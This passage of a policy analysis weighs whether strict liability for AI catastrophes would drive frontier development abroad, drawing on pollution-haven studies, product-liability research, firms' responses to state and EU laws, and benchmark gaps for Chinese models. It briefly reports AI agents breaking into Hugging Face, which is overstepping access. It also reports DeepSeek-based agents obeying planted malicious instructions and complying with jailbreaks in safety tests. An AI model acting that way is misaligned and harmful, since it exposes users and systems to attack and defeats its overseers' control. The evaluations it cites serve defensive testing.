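Even without an insurance rule, passing work to a firm with no money may cost a company more than it saves because, as *Liability and organizational choice* explains, such a firm takes too little care and has more accidents. This can happen only if the company still bears some of the liability, as a developer would under the ARCH Act if it gave its model to a small firm to adapt.

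### Factories and weaker environmental rules abroad

The largest body of research on whether activity leaves a strict jurisdiction concerns pollution rules. Economists call a place whose weak rules attract dirty industry a pollution haven. A factory can escape the cost of pollution control by moving, much as an AI developer can escape liability under an activity-based rule.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined the trade of 130 American manufacturing industries with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. It found that the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports (imports minus exports). For the 20 industries that regulation affected most, the paper attributed to regulation a change in net imports equal to more than half of the total growth in trade, compared with about a tenth for the average industry.

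They also explained why earlier researchers often found no effect. When rules tighten, the dirtiest production may move abroad first. The plants that stay are cleaner, so the industry's average pollution-control cost can fall while its imports rise, and a simple comparison of the two would not show that tighter rules increased imports.

Ederington, Levinson and Minier also found that pollution control is a small part of total costs in most industries and has no visible relationship with their trade. The industries with the highest pollution control costs tend to be the hardest to move. A cement works, for example, has to be near limestone and its customers, because cement is expensive to transport. Once the economists allowed for this, they found that pollution control costs had a significant effect on trade in polluting industries that could move easily, and on imports from developing countries.

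Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed this literature in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and reached a similar conclusion. Strict environmental rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity and affect where companies put their plants, at least in the short run. This is clearest in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But the effects are small compared with general trends in production. Regulation also prompts companies to invent cleaner technology, though the gains don't cover the cost of complying.

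So activity moves when one place tightens its rules, but usually not by much. If AI companies responded like typical factories, a cost gap of 1 percent of sales, as in the earlier example of a harm-based rule, would probably shift too little business to measure.

Smaller costs matter when a product is easier to move. Alberini and Austin describe an earlier study in which Levinson examined state taxes on disposing of hazardous waste, which companies can truck to another state. States with high taxes seemed at first to attract more waste, because states that already received a lot of it had raised their taxes. After correcting for this, Levinson found that the taxes kept waste away. Businesses can send their questions to a different AI model more cheaply than a factory can send its waste to another state.

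These estimates have limits. Researchers have no single good measure of how strict a country's rules are, and the US International Trade Commission notes that rules and emissions tend to change at the same time, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. States also choose whether to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin, in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, suggest that some states may have kept negligence to avoid discouraging business. If so, the evidence on strict liability leaves out the states with the most to lose from it.

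The studies of American trade have a gap that matters more to the objection. *Pollution Havens* (2022) points out that they measure imports into the United States, not changes in production or pollution in other countries. An increase in imports shows that someone else is doing the work, but not that they pollute more in doing it. The studies therefore don't test whether displaced activity goes to less careful people, which is the claim the break-even formula depends on most.

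### Carbon emissions under the European Union's permits

Smoke from a Mexican factory mostly harms Mexicans, but carbon dioxide warms Europe equally whether a factory emits it in Germany or in China. Carbon emissions therefore fit the objection's fourth claim, that the harm comes back. Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Critics predicted carbon leakage, in which heavy industry moves abroad and emits as much as before.

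The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarises a study that found the scheme cut emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012. The scheme's effect on the companies' economic results was either positive or too small to distinguish from zero. The OECD concluded that people had exaggerated the threat to European industry.

If companies cut emissions without losing business, outsiders had little to pick up, and *d* in the formula was close to zero. But the study did not measure emissions outside Europe. If a manufacturer kept its sales steady while importing more steel, some of its emissions would have moved abroad without showing up in the results. Companies also received most of their permits free in those years and could buy more cheaply for much of the time, so the scheme put only mild pressure on them to move emissions abroad.

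### Research spending and new products

American companies have long complained that wider liability makes them less productive and less able to compete with foreign companies. Reuter's *The Economic Consequences of Expanded Corporate Liability* records this complaint from interviews with company officials, but offers only preliminary evidence on whether it is true.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, used data from 1980 to 1984 to test how liability costs affected innovation by American manufacturers. They found that the costs encouraged research and new products up to a point but discouraged them when very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent, for example from 4 percent to 4.6 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one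 would expect if companies were trying to make safer products.

Where a frontier developer would fall on that curve depends on how large it expects its liability costs to be relative to its sales. For a company with $2 billion in sales, expected damages of $10 million a year are only 0.5 percent of sales. A $1 billion insurance premium would be half of sales, and Viscusi and Moore's results give no reason to think the company's research would continue at that level of cost. Their comparison also can't rule out that companies with riskier products do more research for other reasons.

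Galasso and Luo, two economists who study medical technology, have examined legal changes that came from outside the industry. Many states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, and the economists' summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covers 1985 to 2005. They found about 14 percent fewer patents on medical instruments where the caps applied. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely, so weaker liability reduces demand for it.

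*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) attributes the fall mainly to inventors who lived in the states that had passed the caps. The number of inventions at the top and bottom of the range of value didn't change. States that kept stricter rules kept more of their inventors' work, which is nearly the reverse of what critics of strict liability predict. But the caps protected doctors, not the companies that made the instruments. The closest equivalent for AI would be liability for the businesses that use models, which might create a market for safer ones.

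Liability for suppliers had the opposite effect. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after patients sued it. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. DuPont and other suppliers became reluctant to sell to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, found a large fall in implant patents compared with other medical technologies, and no significant change in polymer patents. The suppliers kept inventing for their other customers, while the implant makers lost materials they needed.

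A frontier developer under the ARCH Act would be in a position like DuPont's. A small company might want to buy access to its model for $50,000 a year to build a tool that designs industrial chemicals. If one of the small company's customers could use the tool to make a poison, the developer might decide that $50,000 isn't worth the risk and refuse the sale. The small company could then build its tool on a foreign open-weight model. DuPont's customers couldn't switch so easily, because any other polymer supplier that Americans could sue faced the same risk.

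The most recent of these studies, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2026), follows leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over one type of device, both the companies sued and others that made the same type became less likely to launch new products. Launches of other types of device didn't fall, and Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in patenting. Litigation also seems to have led companies to develop safer devices. Galasso and Luo checked the result against two changes that made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to any company's plans: public access to injury reports, and federal law overriding state law.

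These studies give the objection limited support. Liability can discourage companies from supplying risky products, especially ones that earn them little, but it doesn't generally reduce research. None of the studies measured whether foreign companies took over the lost work. A foreign device maker that sells to American hospitals faces the same lawsuits, so it would have had little advantage.

### Phone apps after Europe's data protection law

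Phone apps are closer to AI models than implants are, because a developer can sell them to Europeans from outside Europe. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs how companies collect and use personal data. It applies to any developer that offers apps to people in the Union, so a developer can't avoid it by moving to California.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by about half. They also modelled how users choose apps and developers decide whether to launch them, and calculated that the law would reduce both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

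Many of the vanished apps must have been trivial or abandoned, but that doesn't explain the whole loss. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40 percent, and that the remaining apps became less intrusive.

This is the strongest statistical evidence that a rule in one market can make digital suppliers withdraw, but it is weaker evidence about strict liability. GDPR makes every developer build ways for users to see, correct and delete their data, which costs a student with one app nearly as much as a company with millions of customers. A liability rule imposes no such upfront cost, and the ARCH Act would not apply to small developers. The comparison is also largely before-and-after, so other changes in the app market could explain some of the fall.

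The law applied to developers outside Europe too, so they had no cheaper way of serving Europeans, and the study does not describe work shifting to careless developers elsewhere. Europeans had fewer apps to choose from, but those that remained treated their data better, as the law intended.

### Where AI developers differ

A study of 130 industries or millions of apps estimates average effects, which are most useful when no single company matters much. Only a few companies train the largest models. If five companies did equal amounts of this work and one left, a fifth of the activity would leave too. An estimate that factories typically lose 2 percent of their business wouldn't help a government predict whether that company would leave.

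The cost of training also limits who could take over the dangerous work. Life Sciences Products needed a small plant and two men who knew how to make Kepone. A training run above the ARCH Act's threshold takes many scarce chips and some of the few people who know how to use them. Small firms entered hazardous industries in the 1970s, but a small judgment-proof firm can't become a frontier developer unless a rich investor pays for it. Adapting a published model costs far less, so the studies of small firms are a better guide to that work.

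A developer that relocates has to persuade its staff to move too, which is harder when skilled people are scarce. The scarcity of chips, however, may make displacement easier. When a steelworks cuts production, its furnace stands idle, but when an AI developer cuts back, another company will want its chips. The leakage rate for computing power could therefore be higher than any that economists have measured in manufacturing, although some of the chips would go to companies under the same rule, which would not count as leakage.

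The largest difference is that no AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale the ARCH Act covers, so nobody can estimate from past disasters how much more careful the threat of paying for one would make developers. Alberini and Austin, by contrast, could count spills every year in every state, and insurers in Texas could look up a driller's record.

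## How AI developers have responded to stricter law in one place

No jurisdiction has adopted a law like the ARCH Act, so nobody has seen how a frontier developer would respond to one. But since 2023 California, Italy and the European Union have each passed or proposed rules that AI companies called too strict, and the companies' statements can be compared with their actions.

### OpenAI's warning about SB 1047

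California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers of the largest models would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to turn such models off. The final text required reasonable care, so it was closer to negligence than to strict liability.

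In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) mainly argued that national security is a federal responsibility. It also predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, and endorsed Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill applied to any business offering its services to Californians, Fortune (2024) reported. A company that incorporated elsewhere would therefore have had the same duties. A developer might have escaped the bill by keeping its models out of California, but it would have given up access to the roughly one in nine Americans who live there, and OpenAI would have had to block users in its home city.

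In August 2024 NDTV carried a report, based on one unnamed person, that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation. But on 23 September, while the bill was still awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, CoStar News (2024) reported that OpenAI had finalised a lease on all 315,000 square feet of a San Francisco building. Newsom had already said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect, so OpenAI may have expected the veto that came six days later.

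In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not say that any of them might leave. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also disagreed with OpenAI about states acting alone, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

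### The state laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the law's main requirements. AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. They must generally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

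New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The Daily Herald describes it as similar in most ways to the other two laws, and Senator Scott Wiener's office calls it the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors.

None of the three laws imposes strict liability or makes developers compensate victims. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. In the earlier hypothetical example, an activity-based strict liability rule cost a developer an extra $70 million a year. So a company's acceptance of SB 53 is very weak evidence of how it would respond to such a rule.

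OpenAI's office leases count against its own prediction about a bill not much harsher than SB 53. In March 2026, after SB 53 had come into force, The Real Deal (2026) reported that the company had subleased about 280,000 square feet in San Francisco, bringing its total there above 1 million. Works reported in *OpenAI Fully Leases 450,000 SF Office Campus in Mountain View, California* that the company had also leased the whole of that campus. Leases are evidence about where staff work, not about training runs or products, and a company growing this fast might have rented even more under a looser law.

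In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI was discussing leaving California for a different reason, to escape scrutiny of its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave", according to Bisnow. The state's attorney general supervises charitable assets in California, so this power, like an activity-based rule, depended partly on OpenAI being there. When he let the restructuring go ahead that October, he listed a commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. The possibility of leaving may have given OpenAI some leverage in the negotiation, even if it was never mentioned.

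By August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was urging California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told him that the requirements might also create a "moat" around established firms, because smaller developers would find the staff and technology harder to afford. OpenAI had said much the same in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules.

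Kimura's point applies only if lawmakers extend the duties to smaller companies. It may explain why a large developer would stay and lobby under an expensive rule that costs its local rivals more. Strict liability for catastrophes gives large developers less of this advantage because expected damages grow with the amount of dangerous work a company does.

### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

The clearest case of a leading AI product leaving a market was in Italy. On 31 March 2023, the Italian data-protection regulator announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The regulator said there was no legal basis for the mass collection of data to train the models, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age declaration, a form for people to object to the use of their data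 in training, and a fuller privacy notice.

In December 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned, and promised to appeal. That implies revenue of less than €1 million, yet OpenAI didn't withdraw from Italy again. Italy mattered to the company beyond its current sales there, partly because other European regulators were watching the case and had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. A single American state has less of this influence, unless other states seem likely to copy its law.

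The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the first days of Italy's block on ChatGPT using the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Search and traffic data suggested greater use of tools for getting around internet blocks. People could also use an OpenAI model without such tools through Microsoft's Bing, which stayed available. An Italian programmer also launched Pizzagpt, a site that passed users' questions to OpenAI's models through the company's paid programming interface.

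Activity therefore did move, some of it to a one-man website with far fewer resources for protecting data. This is a small example of what critics of strict liability fear. But the website still used OpenAI's models, so a liability rule covering the model's developer would have applied there too.

### Products that reached the EU late

Developers have also held back products from the whole European Union. The table gives some of the best-known cases from 2023 to 2025.

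| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Unclear |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | 18 months | Data protection |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 4 weeks | Unclear |
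| Image-reading versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | No licence for EU companies | Not closed | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | Unclear |

All but one of these gaps closed. The law did not cause all of the delay, because companies also stagger launches to add languages or ration computing power. Britain has nearly the same data-protection law as the EU, yet Bard and Claude launched there at the start. That suggests regulators' attitudes, or the convenience of an English-speaking market, also mattered.

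Under the laws that did cause delays, unlike under strict liability alone, developers had something to do or an official to satisfy before they could proceed safely. Ireland's regulator held up Bard because Google hadn't yet supplied its assessment of the privacy risks, and it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' posts. If a legislature added compulsory insurance to strict liability, developers would have to find an insurer before launching, and similar delays would become much more likely.

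Meta used a licence restriction to withdraw Llama models from the EU, which is an unusual method. It refused the licence to individuals living in the EU and companies based there, though Europeans could use products that others built with the models. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment and kept the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025. Because the models were open-weight, the restriction was mostly a contract term, and criminals anywhere could ignore it.

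Developers have dropped their public threats to leave the EU. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply but might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU cities, including Dublin and Paris. The final Act differed from the draft Altman was criticising, so his threat may have won concessions.

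### The liability directive that the EU gave up

Competition arguments had a more visible effect on European lawmakers than on where developers worked. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, the fault-based draft that Abungu and his co-author discussed on the EA Forum. It was meant to help victims prove carelessness by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

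The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, officially because it foresaw no agreement among lawmakers. But business groups had called the directive an unnecessary burden, and the Commission was by then cutting regulation to make Europe more competitive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied giving in to American pressure and linked the broader retreat from regulation to competitiveness. Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through the European Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

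Strict liability may still be politically possible in Europe, even though the EU dropped the fault-based AI Liability Directive. Only months earlier, the EU had adopted its revised Product Liability Directive, which does not require victims to prove carelessness. That directive updated rules every member state already had, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have added a new layer. Lawmakers may have found it easier to accept strict liability as an old rule applied to software than as a new rule aimed at AI.

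The Commission's withdrawal of the directive shows that governments take the fear of losing AI business seriously. It's weak evidence that the fear is justified, because the Commission acted before the directive had applied to any developer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides in Illinois

Developers have rarely had to take a position on liability itself. One occasion was Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, and harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. Those thresholds nearly match the ARCH Act's, but the bill had the opposite effect. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol, would be liable for such a catastrophe only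 if it had caused it intentionally or recklessly.

SB 3444 sets a lighter rule than negligence. Suppose a developer skips a cheap safety test that all its rivals run but its own protocol doesn't mention, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a nerve agent that kills 200 people. The victims' families would have a strong negligence case, but under SB 3444 they would have to prove recklessness, and the company would have chosen which tests to promise in its protocol.

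Under the bill, a developer with a similar protocol would also count as complying if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or if it gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation on certain terms. OpenAI had asked California for something similar in August 2025, in Lehane's (2025) letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

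OpenAI backed SB 3444. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that the bill was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that for highly dangerous activities the law doesn't typically consider the injurer's state of mind.

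Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic opposed immunity and supported liability for harm to children, but that falls far short of endorsing strict liability for catastrophes.

SB 3444 stalled in May 2026, when the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. OpenAI's support for the bill is still revealing because the company is based in California. The governing law usually follows the place of injury, so moving to Illinois would not have protected OpenAI from claims by victims elsewhere. A company worried about damages therefore had reason to lobby in the states where its models might do harm, and little reason to move its headquarters.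 Another reason for its support, according to OpenAI, was its hope that state laws would inform a national framework.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Most of the industry has preferred to respond to strict state laws by asking the federal government to override them. Congress has so far refused, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

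President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase state law.

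Colorado and Utah both backed away from stricter AI rules under pressure from Washington, without first losing an AI company. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In Utah, a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

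The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would threaten most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would probably not affect the ARCH Act, because a duty to pay damages falls in none of those areas. Developers could point out that the Supreme Court has sometimes treated damages claims as state "requirements" that federal law can override, but they would still have to show that strict liability falls within one of the listed areas.

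The bill may soon override fewer state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

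Other proposals could reach further. In September Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described Senate talks on a duty to take reasonable precautions, enforced by the commerce secretary. One part would block states from enforcing their laws on certain risks from AI models. Depending on its wording, that could override a state ARCH Act and leave developers with only a federal duty of reasonable care. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also override some state laws, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act and does not mention liability.

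The industry's case for a single national rule rests mainly on the cost of following many different rules. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, said that inconsistent state rules weigh most on small businesses and might lead some services to withdraw from the states where compliance is hardest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to make them. Weil's distinction between conflicting duties and differing payments applies here too.

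Schruers's association has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

### What ties a developer to a place

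The need to keep staff is AI developers' strongest reason not to move. The most experienced AI researchers are concentrated around San Francisco, where they can change employers without moving house. Suppose a developer with 2,000 engineers loses a tenth of them by moving to another state. If replacing each one costs $1 million in pay and lost time, the move costs $200 million before any spending on buildings. If the move saves $70 million a year, as in the example of an activity-based rule, it pays for itself in about three years. If it saves $20 million a year, recovering the cost takes ten years, and companies in a fast-moving competition seldom plan that far ahead.

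Customers tie developers to a market but not to an office, since OpenAI can sell to Californians from Texas or Dublin.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but they already use huge data centres in Texas and Indiana. Developers choose such places for cheap land and quickly available electricity, both of which are scarce in California. A strict rule in California would therefore drive out little frontier training, because most of it was never done there.

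Moving computing abroad is harder, though companies are doing it. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for data centres in Abu Dhabi and Norway. The American government controls exports of the most advanced chips, so a developer that moved its computing abroad to avoid American liability would still depend on it for equipment. The developer's staff could stay, because engineers can direct a training run from another continent. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

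A legislature that wanted an activity-based rule would have to decide which activity counts. If the rule applied where the chips were located, a San Francisco company could avoid it by renting computers in Norway, without moving any employees. If it applied where managers and engineers directed the work, the company would have to persuade those people to move to avoid it. Moving the chips would not help a developer avoid the ARCH Act, which applies regardless of where the training took place.

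## How close and how careful foreign developers are

Whether displaced work would raise total risk depends on how much of it foreign developers could take on and how dangerous it would be if they did it. Most of the evidence on both questions concerns China, the rival the senators had in mind. China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), release many of their models with open weights, so Americans can use them without dealing with the companies.

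### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how many months open-weight models trail the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the best score on an index of many benchmarks and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching. Epoch warns that this method probably understates the gap, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

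Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails the leading American models depend heavily on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about two months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. According to CAISI, the model did worst against its rivals on tasks that DeepSeek had left out of its technical report.

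The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models only on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company's computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the simulated network. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI cautioned that the results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

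CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of a model OpenAI had released six months before (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The newest estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dates from October and covers the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | General | 4 to 6 months |
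| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was stronger than GLM-5.2 but still well short of the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Given 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

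More recent scores give mixed evidence on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model scored 65 points on another index and the leading Chinese one 47, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. That index had recently changed its method, and a gap in points does not translate directly into months.

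A model six months behind can still do a lot of damage. In October, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How much work foreign developers could take on

Many American customers could already switch. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. The Chinese models are also much cheaper. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus and $6.12 for GLM.

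Those prices suggest that liability alone would move few customers. Even the larger cost disadvantage in the earlier example, 3.5 percent of sales, would add only 53 cents to $15.17. A customer who hasn't switched to save $9 probably has a reason to stay, such as better results on harder work or distrust of a Chinese supplier. Liability would have a larger effect if it led American developers to delay a model or refuse a risky customer, as DuPont refused the implant makers.

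A foreign developer also needs chips to serve the customers it gains. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule limits Chinese companies' ability to rent them abroad. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving those companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so.

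The rule seems likely to slow Chinese developers. According to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's next flagship model was due in November and may slip to early 2027 or later. Chinese chips are a poor substitute for now. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's forthcoming accelerator at 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second and Nvidia's newest at 50 quadrillion.

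If American customers moved to Moonshot's own service, Moonshot would have to serve them with chips it could otherwise use for training. That could slow its research, at least until it bought more computing power with the extra revenue. One percent of Anthropic's $65 billion is $650 million, about six times what Z.ai earned in 2025, so the money would matter if a developer could spend it on chips.

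The shortage of computing in China doesn't limit the use of Chinese open-weight models elsewhere, because an American business can run them on an American cloud, which buys its chips without restriction. The foreign developer supplies no computing and may earn nothing. Export controls therefore limit how much frontier development could reappear in China, but not how much use could shift to models that Chinese companies have already published, a difference that a single leakage rate doesn't show.

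### What followers learn from leaders

Chinese developers may also have made some of their progress by distilling American models, or training on their answers. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. A person quoted in The Business Times said that American safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model.

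If that is right, it supports Gan's assumption that a rival has less to copy when the leader slows down, though nobody has measured how much of the rival's progress comes from copying. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that distillation mostly helps with refining a model after the large initial training runs, which depend on computing power. The ARCH Act's liability for distilled models would give American developers another reason to guard their models' answers.

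But followers also make progress of their own. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with three or four times as many parameters. The analyst who reported the narrowing LiveBench gap credited Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic chips. The more of their progress comes from such work, the sooner followers would catch up if the leader slowed down.

### How the models behave in safety tests

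In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The announcement quoted the commerce secretary praising an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", so CAISI, the NIST center that ran the tests, had a political reason to look for faults.

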